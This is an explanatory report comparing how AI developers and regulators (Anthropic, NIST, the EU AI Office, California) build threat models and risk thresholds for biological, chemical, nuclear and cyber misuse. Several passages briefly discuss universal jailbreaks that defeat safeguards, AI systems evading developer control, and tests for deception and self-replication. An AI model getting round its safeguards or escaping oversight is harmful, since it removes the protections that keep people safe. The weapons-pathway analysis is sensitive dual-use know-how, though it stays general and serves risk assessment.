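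Anthropic's Risk Reports come closest to publishing the reasoning that leads from a threat model to a conclusion about risk. The company issues one every three to six months. Its policy requires each report to set out the threat models, the evidence about what its AI models can do, the safeguards, the remaining risk, and whether the benefits justify that risk. The February 2026 report describes each weapons threat under the same headings: the threat itself, the role of AI, possible magnitude, likelihood, and reasons for giving it priority.

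Anthropic said it was highly uncertain whether its strongest models crossed its threshold for known weapons, and it protected them as if they might, rather than arguing that they were too weak to help. In a trial where participants planned how to acquire a biological weapon, those using Claude Opus 4 without safeguards scored 63 percent, and those with only the internet scored 25 percent. The ratio of 2.53 was below Anthropic's limit of 2.8. But the first score had a margin of plus or minus 13 points, which puts the ratio anywhere from 2.0 to about 3.0, a range that includes the limit. Every participant's plan also contained critical failures.

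The conclusion therefore depends on the safeguards, and Anthropic gets there in four steps:

1. Making a biological weapon takes months, and a non-expert would need dozens of answers over weeks or months.
2. Such a person would therefore need a "universal jailbreak", a trick that gets past the safeguards on almost any question without spoiling the answers.
3. These are rare. Anthropic pays outsiders up to $45,000 for finding one, has had more than 100 people a month looking, and knew of none in public circulation since May 2025.
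4. The remaining risk is "very low but not negligible".

The report also covers other ways to get sustained help, such as buying a secret jailbreak, abusing a trusted customer's access, or stealing the model. Its argument depends heavily on the first step, that an attacker needs sustained help. If someone could get a complete plan in one session and carry it out alone, a jailbreak that worked for an hour might be enough. Anthropic acknowledges this and says it would be less confident in that case, although its filters aim to block short requests too. Mowshowitz thinks the case is realistic, because an attacker may be stuck on only one or two points.

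Anthropic's February report also badly underestimated how much its models were used without the biological filters. It listed who could use them that way: up to 10,000 people at a life sciences company, users of a product for the US government, and a few hundred others. A footnote considered periods when the filters were down, and expected them to be rare. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters also failed to run on contractors' conversations from May 2025 to April 2026. According to Mowshowitz, about 50,000 people were involved, and the cause was a label that marked their traffic as internal. Anthropic disclosed the mistake in August. Readers of the February report can see which assumption the mistake undermined, which would not have been possible if Anthropic had only stated that the risk was low.

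#### Novel weapons and the missing pathway

For novel weapons, the February report instead rates the risk as low because of the models' limits, though "with substantial uncertainty". It states that Anthropic had not yet developed detailed threat models of which kinds of AI help would matter most, and this makes the test results hard to interpret. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.60 on questions about creative biology, where people with PhDs scored 0.14. Yet when experts used AI to write a demanding virology protocol, their attempts averaged 5.6 critical failures, and Anthropic had decided in advance that 1.8 would be enough to rule out the danger. The first result looks alarming and the second reassuring. Which one matters more depends on the pathway, specifically whether a real team would get stuck on ideas or on reliable execution.

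The August report estimated the probability of this threat. As Mowshowitz describes the estimates, each capable actor has a 1 to 10 percent chance of attempting such a weapon, each attempt has a 1 to 10 percent chance of success, and a successful weapon has a 5 to 20 percent chance of use per decade. The overall estimates run from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade. Both are ten times what multiplying the three ranges gives for a single actor (1 in 200,000 to 1 in 500), which would fit about ten actors.

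Mowshowitz finds the ranges too low, particularly the chance of use, given the history of accidental releases. He also objects to treating 1 in 50 as the high end when the threat model is so uncertain. The width of the range matters too, because for an event that did about $16 trillion in harm, which is one estimate Anthropic cites for COVID-19 in the United States, expected losses would run from $80 million to $32 billion per year. Anthropic rated the biological risk as low, but Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic has no strict definition of "low" or "very low". Readers therefore can't tell whether the rating should change if there were 20 capable actors instead of ten.

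METR reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February report, using some material that Anthropic has not published. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR objected that the threat model overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially, and so add to the danger, before automating it fully. METR had no complaint about how Anthropic presented the evidence.

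### Vague words and unpublished detail

The thresholds depend on terms that the companies don't define, such as "significantly help", "meaningful counterfactual assistance" and "reasonably hardened targets". Whether a model crosses a threshold therefore depends on the judgment of whoever applies it, usually an employee of the company that wants to release the model. Developers can be more exact. Amazon's researchers, for example, define "material uplift" as a minimum improvement on a grading scale.

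Anthropic says in its policy that AI is changing too fast to specify in advance which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. When it stopped using fixed tests in 2024, it explained that they may miss new dangers or set off alarms too early, and that its most accurate tests change often. It now asks for a strong argument that the risk is low, but concedes that developers may differ greatly on what makes a good argument. OpenAI likewise makes a "holistic judgment" after looking at all the evidence, and says it has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule out that they were.

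That last practice reduces the harm from vague wording, because a company in doubt adds safeguards. Anthropic did the same with known weapons. But the practice works only while the safeguards have few enough drawbacks that a company will accept them without knowing they are needed. Anthropic notes that extending its filters to everything relevant to novel weapons could hold back useful medical research, and it isn't sure the benefits would outweigh the drawbacks. When safeguards might do more harm than good, the company needs to know whether the model has crossed the threshold.

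The threat models behind the thresholds are mostly private. OpenAI says it maintains one for each tracked category and that the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of its leaders, approves them. Its framework includes only a short description of the associated risk. Anthropic publishes more but removes some parts, including one of the eight ways an attacker might get sustained help and an entire section on safeguards. Its stated reasons include legal duties, trade secrets, privacy and public safety.

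Public safety is a serious reason to withhold parts of a threat model. An attacker could use a full pathway for a biological weapon, with the bottlenecks marked, to learn where others fail and where to look for help. A list of safeguards and their weak points would be nearly as useful. But this argument applies mainly to the attack steps and the defences. An attacker learns nothing useful from the baseline year, the number of actors a company assumes, or the number of deaths it counts as catastrophic. Outsiders need these details to compare companies' thresholds, and the companies could publish them now.

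A trusted outsider can review dangerous details that are withheld from the public. Anthropic gives the complete reports to at least 200 employees and says it is working towards regular outside review. So far its policy requires outside review only when a report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated research and the public version omits information needed to judge the risk. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its mission, can also request a review, but according to Mowshowitz it had not done so for the August report. Important parts of a report on biological weapons could therefore be redacted, and the policy would not require anyone outside the company to check them unless the trust asked for a review.

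## What governments and standards bodies ask for

A government can ask an AI developer to write down the threat model behind its thresholds, and can ask to read the parts that are too dangerous to publish. NIST's guidelines give the most detail on what to write, but they are voluntary and don't require developers to send the record to anyone. The European Union's Code of Practice leaves more of the detail to developers, but those who sign it have to show a regulator what they write.

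### NIST's record for each threat profile

A threat profile's four items are only the start of what the U.S. AI Safety Institute recommends in its second draft. For each profile, developers should also estimate how likely the harm is and how large it would be, which turns the threat model into a risk model. The institute recommends keeping a record of:

- how the developer chose its profiles, and why it thinks they cover enough ground;
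- how it will update the list as new kinds of misuse appear;
- which tests it ran against each profile, with the results and a sample of the test data;
- how those tests relate to the harm, and how uncertain the link is;
- how its past risk assessments compare with what happened once similar models were in use.

The first entry would require a developer to defend its choice of scenarios. A developer that profiled nine of the hundreds of possible cyberattacks, for example, would have to explain why it stopped at nine. The last entry would show over time whether the developer's assessments are any good. However, the institute asks for it only where the information is relevant and accessible, and reports of real attacks involving AI are still scarce.

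Few tests reproduce the harmful task, so the institute sorts them by how closely they resemble it. The closest match is essentially the same task, such as an authorised attempt to break into a real computer system. Other tests use a safe substitute, a single step of the task, or a different task that needs similar skills. The loosest match is a task that is easier than the real one, which is informative mainly when the model fails. A model that can't spot a security flaw in a few lines of code probably can't find one in an operating system, but passing the easier test doesn't mean it could do the real task.

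The institute recommends that developers testing their safeguards compare the testers' skill, time and money with those of the attacker in the profile. If the testers have less, the developer can compensate by giving them more access to the model or by splitting the task into parts. Without such an adjustment, two weeks of failed attempts would be weak evidence that the safeguards would stop a group that has six months.

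The guidelines cover only deliberate misuse, not harm that an AI system causes without anyone intending it. But they include some harms that company thresholds for catastrophe leave out, such as AI-generated sexual images of children.

### What the appendices add

The institute added two appendices to the second draft, one on chemical and biological misuse and one on cyber misuse. The first appendix suggests starting with three types of scenario: releasing a known agent that could start an epidemic, releasing a chemical or a non-contagious agent in a crowded place, and designing a new or enhanced agent. Developers then rank their scenarios by how severe the harm would be, how much difference the model would make, and how likely models are to overcome the barriers in the period being assessed.

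According to the appendix, a developer mainly needs detailed profiles when its model may go beyond what malicious actors can already get. Other developers can usually compare their model with existing ones. This saves small companies a lot of work, but it assumes that someone else has assessed the existing models properly.

The same appendix says that information that may be useful to share publicly includes the general method, the broad categories of actor and how a developer selects its experts. It says that detailed scenarios, attack steps, pathogen names and risk estimates for specific scenarios may need to stay within a limited group. Restricting the risk estimates is harder to justify, because they would help an attacker very little. In the cyber appendix, the institute encourages developers to publish their estimates where possible.

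The cyber appendix also gives a simple way to estimate how much a model adds to common attacks. It distinguishes automation, which lets each attacker make more attempts, from attainment, which makes attempts more likely to succeed, and accessibility, which brings in more attackers. In the institute's example, a model automates a task that takes up 20 percent of an attacker's time. Each attack then takes 80 percent as long, so the attacker can make 25 percent more of them. In general, if a model automates a share $f$ of the work, the number of attacks rises by a factor of

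$$\frac{1}{1-f}$$

Automating half the work doubles the number of attacks, and automating 90 percent multiplies it by ten. SaferAI's researchers estimated ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies at $102 million a year, so the 25 percent increase would add about $25 million.

The institute warns that the true effect could be smaller, because each extra target may be harder to break into, or larger, because cheaper attacks may attract more criminals. The formula also assumes that attackers spend all the time they save on further attacks, but fear of the police might stop them from doing so. The three categories also leave out how much harm each successful attack causes.

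For rare and very damaging attacks, the institute suggests multiplying the damage by the increase in likelihood. If a model raised the yearly chance of a $10 billion attack from 1 to 1.5 percent, it would add $50 million a year in expected harm.

### What commenters wanted changed

More than 70 experts from industry, universities and civil society commented on the first draft, released in July 2024, according to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. In the update, NIST added the appendices, put more emphasis on marginal risk, and made the guidelines easier for developers of open models to apply.

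Some criticism of the first draft still applies to the second. The think tank IAPS had asked for attention to affordances, meaning the tools and permissions a model has. The second draft recommends testing models with the tools an attacker would have, but its threat profile still has no entry for tools or permissions. A chatbot and an agent that can run programs on a company's servers could therefore have the same profile.

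The Center for Data Innovation's *Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) raised the problem of misuse that spreads through networks of AI systems. It also recommended that the institute separate predictable risks from those that depend on context. The institute's second draft discusses agents that could carry out a whole attack, but its profiles still describe an actor and a chain of tasks. That format suits an attack by a single actor better than a failure that spreads among many agents belonging to different people.

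Abbate and Lekas, writing for a software industry association, welcomed the institute's openness about how hard it is to profile malicious actors. That openness counts in the draft's favour, but a company could use the difficulty to excuse a vague profile.

The most important gap in the AI Safety Institute's draft guidance is that it sets no limit on acceptable risk. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025) lists risk thresholds first among its five proposed changes. The institute tells developers to judge a release against their own risk tolerance, so a developer could follow every recommendation, estimate a high risk and release the model anyway. A single limit for every kind of misuse would be difficult to set, especially where the estimates are poor, but the institute could at least have asked developers to state their own limit before seeing the test results.

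### Europe's required steps

The AI Office's Code of Practice sets out a sequence. A developer identifies the risks from its model, writes scenarios for each (Measure 2.2), models the pathways to harm (Measure 3.3) and estimates their probability and severity (Measure 3.4). It then decides whether the risk is acceptable. Every developer to which the safety chapter applies must consider at least four risks:

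- **Weapons:** chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
- **Cyber offence:** large-scale, sophisticated attacks, including on critical infrastructure.
- **Harmful manipulation:** distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions.

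For weapons and cyberattacks, the Code covers both models that significantly lower the barriers for malicious actors and models that significantly increase the damage they can do. The second category covers skilled attackers, whom many company thresholds omit. Unlike most company policies, the Code also lists manipulation, which may involve no single moment of attack and no obvious victim.

To help developers find pathways, the Code lists 37 possible sources of risk: 14 capabilities, ten propensities, and 13 affordances and features of the model's surroundings. For a ransomware threat model, the relevant entries would include offensive cyber ability, how easily users can remove the model's safeguards, and the number and motivation of potential attackers. Unreliability, a propensity, could also matter because it might ruin an attack. The developer still has to put the relevant entries in order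 and find the bottleneck.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the safety chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models. But the chapter leaves the number of scenarios and their level of detail to what is "appropriate", which the Code defines as suitable and necessary for the purpose. One company might write a paragraph on cyberattacks and another 50 detailed scenarios, and both could argue that they had complied.

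This flexibility is defensible, because a fixed number would encourage companies to pad their lists, and a model with few dangerous abilities needs fewer scenarios than a model with many. The Code is stricter about method and requires risk modelling that is at least "state of the art". But it lets developers express the resulting estimate in almost any form, so a company could run a detailed simulation and report its estimate only as "moderate".

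Vague scenarios could also help a developer avoid later work. The Code relaxes some requirements, including outside testing, for a model that is at least as safe as an earlier one. A model qualifies only if the developer does not reasonably foresee any "materially different" scenario for it. If the existing scenario is just "criminals use the model to attack a company", almost any new method of attack will fit it. The Code limits this problem by also requiring that the new model score no higher than the old one on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible or harmless differences.

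#### What the regulator sees

Before releasing a model, a signatory must send the AI Office a report with the results of its risk modelling, its estimates, and its assumptions about how people will use the model. The report must also describe the foreseeable conditions under which the signatory's case for release would no longer hold. Such a description would have been useful for Anthropic's argument about biological weapons, which depended on attackers needing help over weeks or months. The report must include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test, so that the regulator can examine more than the scores.

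Signatories can't redact this report unless national security law requires it. They publish a summary only as far as is necessary to assess or reduce the risks, and they can remove from it sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safeguards.

*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the safety chapter. Meta is not on the list. Companies that don't sign are still subject to the AI Act and have to show in some other way that they comply.

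### What the AI Office did in 2026

The AI Office gained the power to enforce these rules on August 2, 2026. It can now demand documents, run its own tests and request corrective measures. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the office sent developers its first formal requests for information on August 24.

The AI Office also chairs a taskforce of signatories that discusses how to apply the Code. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* describes a meeting on July 17 where the Office explained how data on the use of released models can improve risk assessments. For example, a threat model might include the assumption that few people try to use a model for hacking, and records of actual requests would help the developer check whether that is true.

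The same meeting discussed "marginal-risk" clauses in company policies, here meaning clauses that let a developer go ahead with a more capable model because a competitor has released a potentially unsafe one. In the AI Office's view, developers should use them only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards. This puts some limit on the argument that one more dangerous model makes little difference, but both "exceptional" and "appropriate" are open to interpretation.

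The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published in October, examines who inside a company should be responsible for these risks. It includes a checklist for dividing the work among those who oversee risks, those who manage them, those who support and monitor that work, and those who check that the system is adequate. Clear responsibility should help, since somebody has to notice when a threat model is out of date. But the study doesn't address how many scenarios a company needs.

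Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, argues that access to documents is not enough, because developers still decide what "safe" means, which test results are conclusive and when to stop testing, and are not required to disclose these as decisions. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make these choices visible without dictating them.

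Her criticism is strongest when applied to what the public can find out. Under the Code, signatories must record their key decisions and justify their choice of methods. The AI Office can ask for that record, so it may be able to find out why a company wrote three cyber scenarios instead of 30. Outside researchers, who might be the first to notice a missing scenario, generally can't. A common way of recording these choices would also let the AI Office compare companies.

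### California's named pathways

California's SB 53 takes a different approach, because its definition of catastrophic risk specifies how the harm has to come about. Besides reaching the law's minimum for casualties or damage, an incident must involve an advanced model doing at least one of the following:

1. giving expert-level help with creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
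2. acting without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack, or to do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
3. evading the control of its developer or user.

Both threat models are brief, and California's is surprisingly narrow. If a gang used a model to find flaws and write malicious code but directed each step itself, the attack would probably fall outside California's cyber pathway, even if it did $2 billion in damage. The European Code would cover the same attack if it was large and sophisticated enough. The gap in California's definition will shrink as AI agents do more of the work in cyberattacks, but people will still be able to keep an attack outside the definition by supervising the agents.

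The law also sets a baseline by excluding risks from information that is publicly available in a substantially similar form from a source other than a general-purpose AI model of this kind. The exclusion therefore doesn't grow when another developer releases a model that gives the same answers. This partly avoids the problem of a baseline that rises with every release, but the exclusion covers only information and not what an agent can do.

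Large developers must publish a framework that explains how they set thresholds and assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their assessments. They may redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but they must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as they safely can. The law does not require them to publish the steps of each threat model, so a company can comply by publishing a one-sentence threshold and a general account of how it tests whether a model has reached it.

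### Britain and China

The UK's AI Security Institute tests models but does not regulate their developers. In 2024, researchers from the institute and GovAI published a template for arguing that a model is not capable enough to pose an unacceptable cyber risk. The developer starts with risk models, derives tasks that stand in for the real attacks, specifies the test conditions, and connects the results to its safety claim. The template makes the link between threat model and test explicit, so a critic can object to a particular step, such as the choice of a stand-in task that is harder than the real attack.

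This kind of argument works only while models fail. After the Zero Energy results, OpenAI could hardly use it for attacks on company networks by its two latest models. It would have to rely on safeguards or on limiting who can use the models.

In China, Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI published a voluntary framework in 2025 that analyses each risk by the model's deployment environment, the source of the threat, and the capability that enables the harm. The framework sets "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" for intolerable risks. When the laboratory applied the framework to recent models, it tested for misuse in cyberattacks and biology, and also for deception, self-replication and collusion between AI systems, where the threat can come from the AI system itself.

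A separate heading for the environment is an advantage over NIST's four items, because the same model may be harmless in a chat window and dangerous when connected to laboratory equipment. The three headings don't include the order of the steps or a baseline, so an analyst would have to add both before estimating how much difference the model makes.

### Who has to write what, and who can read it

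| | What it asks for | What it leaves open | Who can see the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST draft | Profiles, a risk assessment for each, reasons for the selection, and matching tests | How much risk is acceptable | Whoever the developer chooses |
| EU Code | Scenarios, risk modelling, and estimates of probability and severity | The number of scenarios and their detail | The AI Office in full, and the public in summary |
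| California's SB 53 | A published framework and summaries of risk assessments | The steps within each pathway | The public, with redactions |

A developer could combine these approaches by using NIST's list to prepare the file it sends to the AI Office, then publishing the parts that wouldn't help an attacker. The AI Office would have a fuller record to check, and companies would not need to disclose anything more dangerous than they do now.

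The U.S. AI Safety Institute also suggests that developers share threat profiles with each other and, where it is safe, with the public. Small companies could then use profiles that they lack the expertise to write. If two companies tested their models against the same profile, their results would be easier to compare because both tests would be based on the same assumptions about the attacker. But companies that relied only on shared profiles would all miss the same scenarios, so each developer would still need to look for other threats itself.

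## How biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber threat models differ

Threat models use the same fields to describe an attack with any kind of weapon, but the main obstacle depends on the weapon. A criminal can attempt a cyberattack from a laptop and try again an hour later. A group that wants a biological weapon needs a laboratory and months of work, and a state that wants a nuclear weapon needs material that other governments watch closely.

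| Question | Biological | Chemical | Nuclear | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which steps are physical? | Most steps after planning | Most steps after planning | Nearly all the hard ones | Almost none |
| What is scarce? | Materials and, some argue, hands-on skill | Material in large amounts | Controlled material | Skilled people's time |
| How often do people try? | Very rarely | Rarely | A few states, over decades | All the time |
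| How does harm grow? | It can spread by itself | With the amount released | One weapon can destroy a city | Usually with the number of victims |
| How fast do attackers learn from failure? | Over weeks or months | Slowly, with a risk of discovery | Over years | Often within minutes |
| What data exist? | Almost none in public | A few past attacks | The histories of state programmes | Loss reports, surveys and realistic tests |

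### Physical steps set a ceiling

Suppose an attack has some steps that need only information and others that need physical work. If the attacker completes the information steps 20 percent of the time and the physical steps 0.1 percent of the time, 0.02 percent of attempts succeed. An AI model that makes the information steps certain to succeed raises this to 0.1 percent, and better advice on those steps can't raise it further. A purely digital attack doesn't have this limit because it has no physical steps.

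Anterola and colleagues argue on similar grounds that even a great deal of help with information may not substantially raise the chance of a successful biological attack. In this example the absolute increase is small, but the chance is still five times higher. If a successful attack would kill ten million people, expected deaths per attempt rise from 2,000 to 10,000. A physical bottleneck is therefore less reassuring for a weapon that could start a pandemic than for one that could harm a single crowd.

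A model could also make a lack of physical resources less limiting. The U.S. AI Safety Institute notes that a model can't supply a laboratory, but it might help people work out the minimum resources they need or find an alternative when their first choice is unavailable.

### Biological weapons: few attempts and harm that spreads

The size of a biological attack can depend more on how the disease spreads than on how much of it the attacker makes. If each infected person infects two others, one case grows to a total of 2,047 after ten rounds of infection. If each infects 1.1 others on average, the total after ten rounds is about 19. If each infects 0.9, the outbreak dies out after an average of ten cases. Uncertainty about this one number can change the estimated harm per successful attack a hundredfold, even before accounting for how doctors and governments would respond.

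The other terms are no easier to estimate, since there are almost no past attacks to check them against. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), key evidence about malicious actors and their bottlenecks is confidential, and rules often prohibit testing because it is dangerous.

Most available tests cover the early stages of the pathway. On a test of practical virology knowledge, the best models score about 52 percent and human experts about 22 percent. Anterola and colleagues found no agreed AI tests for the later stages of preparing and delivering a weapon, although they consider the potential consequences highest at those stages. A developer with excellent evidence about planning could therefore have almost none about the steps most likely to stop an attacker.

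Biological attackers also learn slowly from failure. In the Active Site trial, novices could try each task as often as they liked over 39 four-hour sessions, yet very few completed the core tasks. An attacker working in secret would probably have worse equipment, and a failed attack could alert the police before the attacker could try again.

### The dispute over hands-on skill

In biology, "tacit knowledge" means skill that people learn by doing and can't fully put into words. If a lack of it is the main obstacle for most would-be attackers, written advice from an AI model will help them little. If it is a minor obstacle, good advice from a model could remove much of what holds them back.

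Ouagrham-Gormley, in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, argues that the need for hands-on know-how is a major barrier to making biological weapons. Her best evidence comes from the Soviet Union, where scientists at a Russian institute designed a weapon and sent detailed instructions and samples to a factory in Kazakhstan. The factory's staff could not make the weapon until the designers came to work beside them. Reaching production took five years, partly because the staff had to adapt the process to local equipment and conditions.

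She adds that much of this knowledge belongs to teams, so it is lost when they split up. This knowledge is especially hard to build in secret programmes, because secrecy precautions stop their members from learning from each other. Each stage of making a weapon needs different skills, but most assessments of new technology look only at the first. A novice also can't tell when an AI model's advice is wrong.

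Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that safety assessments rely too heavily on tacit knowledge as a barrier. They describe a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical work to build an explosive, and they contend that people can put the key elements of such a project into words. They report that three AI models from 2024 gave accurate guidance on recovering a live virus. Jia, Chandler Bostock, Mak and four colleagues at SecureBio (2026) write in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the simplest route to misuse requires only basic laboratory skills.

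The two sides are partly discussing different pathways. The Soviet factory was meant to produce a military weapon, while Jia and colleagues are considering the easiest way for someone to cause harm. The need for hands-on skill could be a formidable barrier to the first but only a modest one to the second. If a threat model specifies only a "biological weapon", two experts could give very different probabilities for the same step and both be right, because they may have different pathways in mind.

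Each side's historical evidence also has weaknesses. The Kazakh staff had documents, which can't answer questions the way an AI model can, and some of what the visiting designers passed on may have been ordinary information missing from the instructions. On the other side, making an explosive differs from working with viruses, and a single case chosen because it succeeded doesn't show how many people failed. Accurate guidance from a model also doesn't show that a novice could follow it.

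The Active Site trial gives both sides something to cite. Hong and colleagues found that participants with and without AI rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. That fits the idea that people need to see a skill performed. But if hands-on skill were the whole problem, AI should have helped least with the most hands-on work, and the results point the other way. Among participants who attended nearly every session, 80 percent of those with AI succeeded at growing cells, compared with 63 percent of those without. The models did worse on a task that depended on planning and choosing the right supplies, where they often gave wrong answers. (The comparison leaves out people who dropped out, so the two groups may not have been perfectly matched.)

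Rodriguez and colleagues' later reanalysis of that planning task supports the same interpretation. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reports that leading models had become better than experienced laboratory workers at finding errors in written procedures. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that general-purpose models can already provide some kinds of tacit knowledge. On balance, hands-on skill looks like a real barrier, but a weaker one than the trial's headline result suggested. There is much less evidence about the later stages, which no public trial has tested in a laboratory.

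Automation could make the dispute moot by moving the skill from the user to a machine. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes AutoDNA, a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University where AI agents turn plain-language requests into DNA experiments. People still built and stocked the laboratory and stepped in when equipment failed, and its demonstrations did not involve cells or animals. If such laboratories become common, an unskilled person's main obstacle could be getting access to one. That would give the owners a reason to check who their customers are and what they order.

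The dispute over whether hands-on skill is a severe bottleneck matters least for trained scientists, who already have much of that skill. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that experts in neighbouring fields may use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge. CSIS describes work in which experts used AI to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of the nearly 300 they made and tested worked. A novice could not have done this, so a threat model limited to novices would miss it. For novices, an analyst who can't settle the dispute can calculate the risk twice, with hands-on skill as a severe bottleneck and as a mild one, and publish both results.

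### Chemical weapons: harm that depends on quantity

The harm from a chemical weapon is roughly proportional to the amount that reaches people. To harm ten times as many people, an attacker needs about ten times as much material and has to buy or produce it without anyone noticing.

This links an attack's harm to its chance of success, which analysts often estimate separately. Suppose each purchase has a 10 percent chance of alerting a supplier. One purchase goes unnoticed 90 percent of the time, but ten purchases all go unnoticed only 35 percent of the time. An attack that is ten times as large and needs ten purchases instead of one therefore has less than half the chance of getting that far, so its expected harm is only about four times as high. An analyst who combined the large attack's harm with the small attack's success rate would greatly overestimate the risk.

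AI could raise the risk of a chemical attack by helping with planning or laboratory work. But the U.S. AI Safety Institute points out that some actors can already get industrial chemicals from legitimate suppliers, so a model helps them less. A model also can't carry out an attack alone, because someone has to obtain, handle and release the chemicals.

Past biological and chemical attacks are too few to give a reliable base rate, but they offer some guidance. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo worked on both kinds of weapon. Its biological attacks failed, while its chemical attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed more than a dozen people. This fits the view that chemical attacks are easier to carry out but do more limited harm, though one group is weak evidence.

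Developers usually put biological and chemical weapons in one threshold. This makes sense for the early steps, since both kinds of weapon require laboratory work and supplies, but not for the size of the harm. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons, for example, covers both. Until May 2026 it required harm far beyond that of COVID-19, and it now requires harm at least comparable to it. A chemical attack would need an implausible amount of material to kill that many people, so in practice the threshold applies to biological weapons. The U.S. AI Safety Institute more usefully groups chemical scenarios with those involving biological agents that don't spread from person to person.

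### Nuclear weapons: why developers treat them apart

Only nine states have nuclear weapons. The main obstacle to building them is fissile material, which sustains the chain reaction in a nuclear explosion. Making it takes large facilities and leaves traces that inspectors and satellites can detect. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, Allison and Herzog (2025) explain that the final assembly of a weapon is much harder to observe, so inspectors have long concentrated on the material.

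Anthropic leaves nuclear weapons out of its thresholds because an AI model can explain the physics without bringing an ordinary person meaningfully closer to a weapon. OpenAI also sets them aside, because much of the information needed to study them is classified. Another reason to leave them out is that the realistic actors are states, which a threshold about helping novices doesn't describe, and intelligence agencies know far more about state nuclear programmes than an AI company does. The U.S. AI Safety Institute lists nuclear weapons among the possible forms of misuse, but neither of its two appendices covers them.

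AI developers still differ in which weapons they group under one threshold. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) reproduces its members' wording as of May that year. Amazon, Anthropic and Microsoft had thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together, while OpenAI's covered only biological and chemical ones. Amazon's threshold applied to a model that would enable a non-expert to "reliably produce and deploy" any of the four. A model could hardly ever meet that standard for a nuclear weapon, because instructions don't supply the material, so the same wording sets a very different test for each type of weapon.

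Leaving the subject to governments has a drawback, because AI may help states that already have scientists, factories and civilian reactors. Allison and Herzog describe a race between technologies that help a state build a weapon in secret and technologies that help others detect it. They represent the balance as

$$\text{RAI}(t) = P(t) - D(t)$$

where $P$ is the ability to evade detection and $D$ the ability to detect. They start $P$ at 20 and $D$ at 50, so the index begins at −30, in the detectors' favour. In their model, AI makes $P$ grow quickly before levelling off, whereas $D$ rises in jumps, usually after a crisis such as the discovery of Iraq's secret programme in 1991. The units are arbitrary, and Allison and Herzog present the index as a way to organise the analysis and not as a forecast.

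The scholar Montgomery objects that states may struggle to absorb new technology into their nuclear programmes, as they have in the past. One reply is that general-purpose AI is so common that most states will already have people who know how to use it. This reply is more convincing for calculation and design than for running an industrial plant.

A nuclear threat model includes the chance of detection, which most cyber models can leave out. If a secret programme takes ten years and has a 20 percent chance of discovery each year, it has about an 11 percent chance of staying hidden until it is finished. If AI cuts the work to five years, that chance rises to about 33 percent, even if AI does nothing to conceal the programme. Assessors of AI's effect should therefore ask how much time it saves as well as whether it makes a step possible. The actors are few enough to count, and the histories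 of past programmes provide a rough base rate for states. There is no base rate for terrorists because no terrorist group has built a nuclear weapon.

### Cyberattacks: many attempts and fast feedback

If each attempt has a 5 percent chance of success and the attempts are independent, an attacker needs 14 attempts for a better-than-even chance. That takes 14 hours at one attempt an hour, but seven years at one every six months, which might be too fast a pace for a biological weapon. Real cyberattacks are less favourable to the attacker than this calculation suggests, because repeated failures can alert the victim, but a criminal who doesn't care which company pays can move on to another.

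Fast feedback also helps developers train the models. CSIS points out that AI development rewards skills that are easy to check, and a computer can immediately check whether code works. This helps explain why AI has advanced faster in hacking than in laboratory work. AI has already carried out whole attacks on simulated company networks without human help, so a cyber threat model has to allow for attackers with almost no skill of their own.

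Attackers can now replace some of that skill by buying more computing. In the 32-step simulated attack that Anterola and colleagues use as evidence, giving models ten times as much computing improved their performance by up to 59 percent, with no sign of levelling off. The resources field of a cyber threat model should therefore include a computing budget. Anterola and colleagues also warn that their method, which adds AI-assisted attacks as a fraction of existing ones, may give too low a figure once AI runs attacks by itself, because the number of attacks would then depend more on how much computing criminals can buy than on their number.

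Cyber threat models draw on better data than biological, chemical and nuclear ones. Victims report losses, surveys help account for unreported ones, and testers can let an AI model attack a realistic network without hurting anyone. Analysts can therefore estimate a baseline for common crimes and check whether it changes. These advantages mostly disappear for rare catastrophes, such as a week-long national blackout. Cyberattacks can also spread by themselves, as diseases do, and several of the costliest on record were worms.

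### When defenders have the same model

A model that finds software flaws can help defenders as well as criminals, so the Frontier Model Forum advises developers to consider the balance between the two sides and update their threat models as it shifts. One of Meta's cyber thresholds concerns AI that can find and exploit critical flaws "before defenders can find and patch them". Under that wording, a model above the threshold could later fall below it if defenders became faster.

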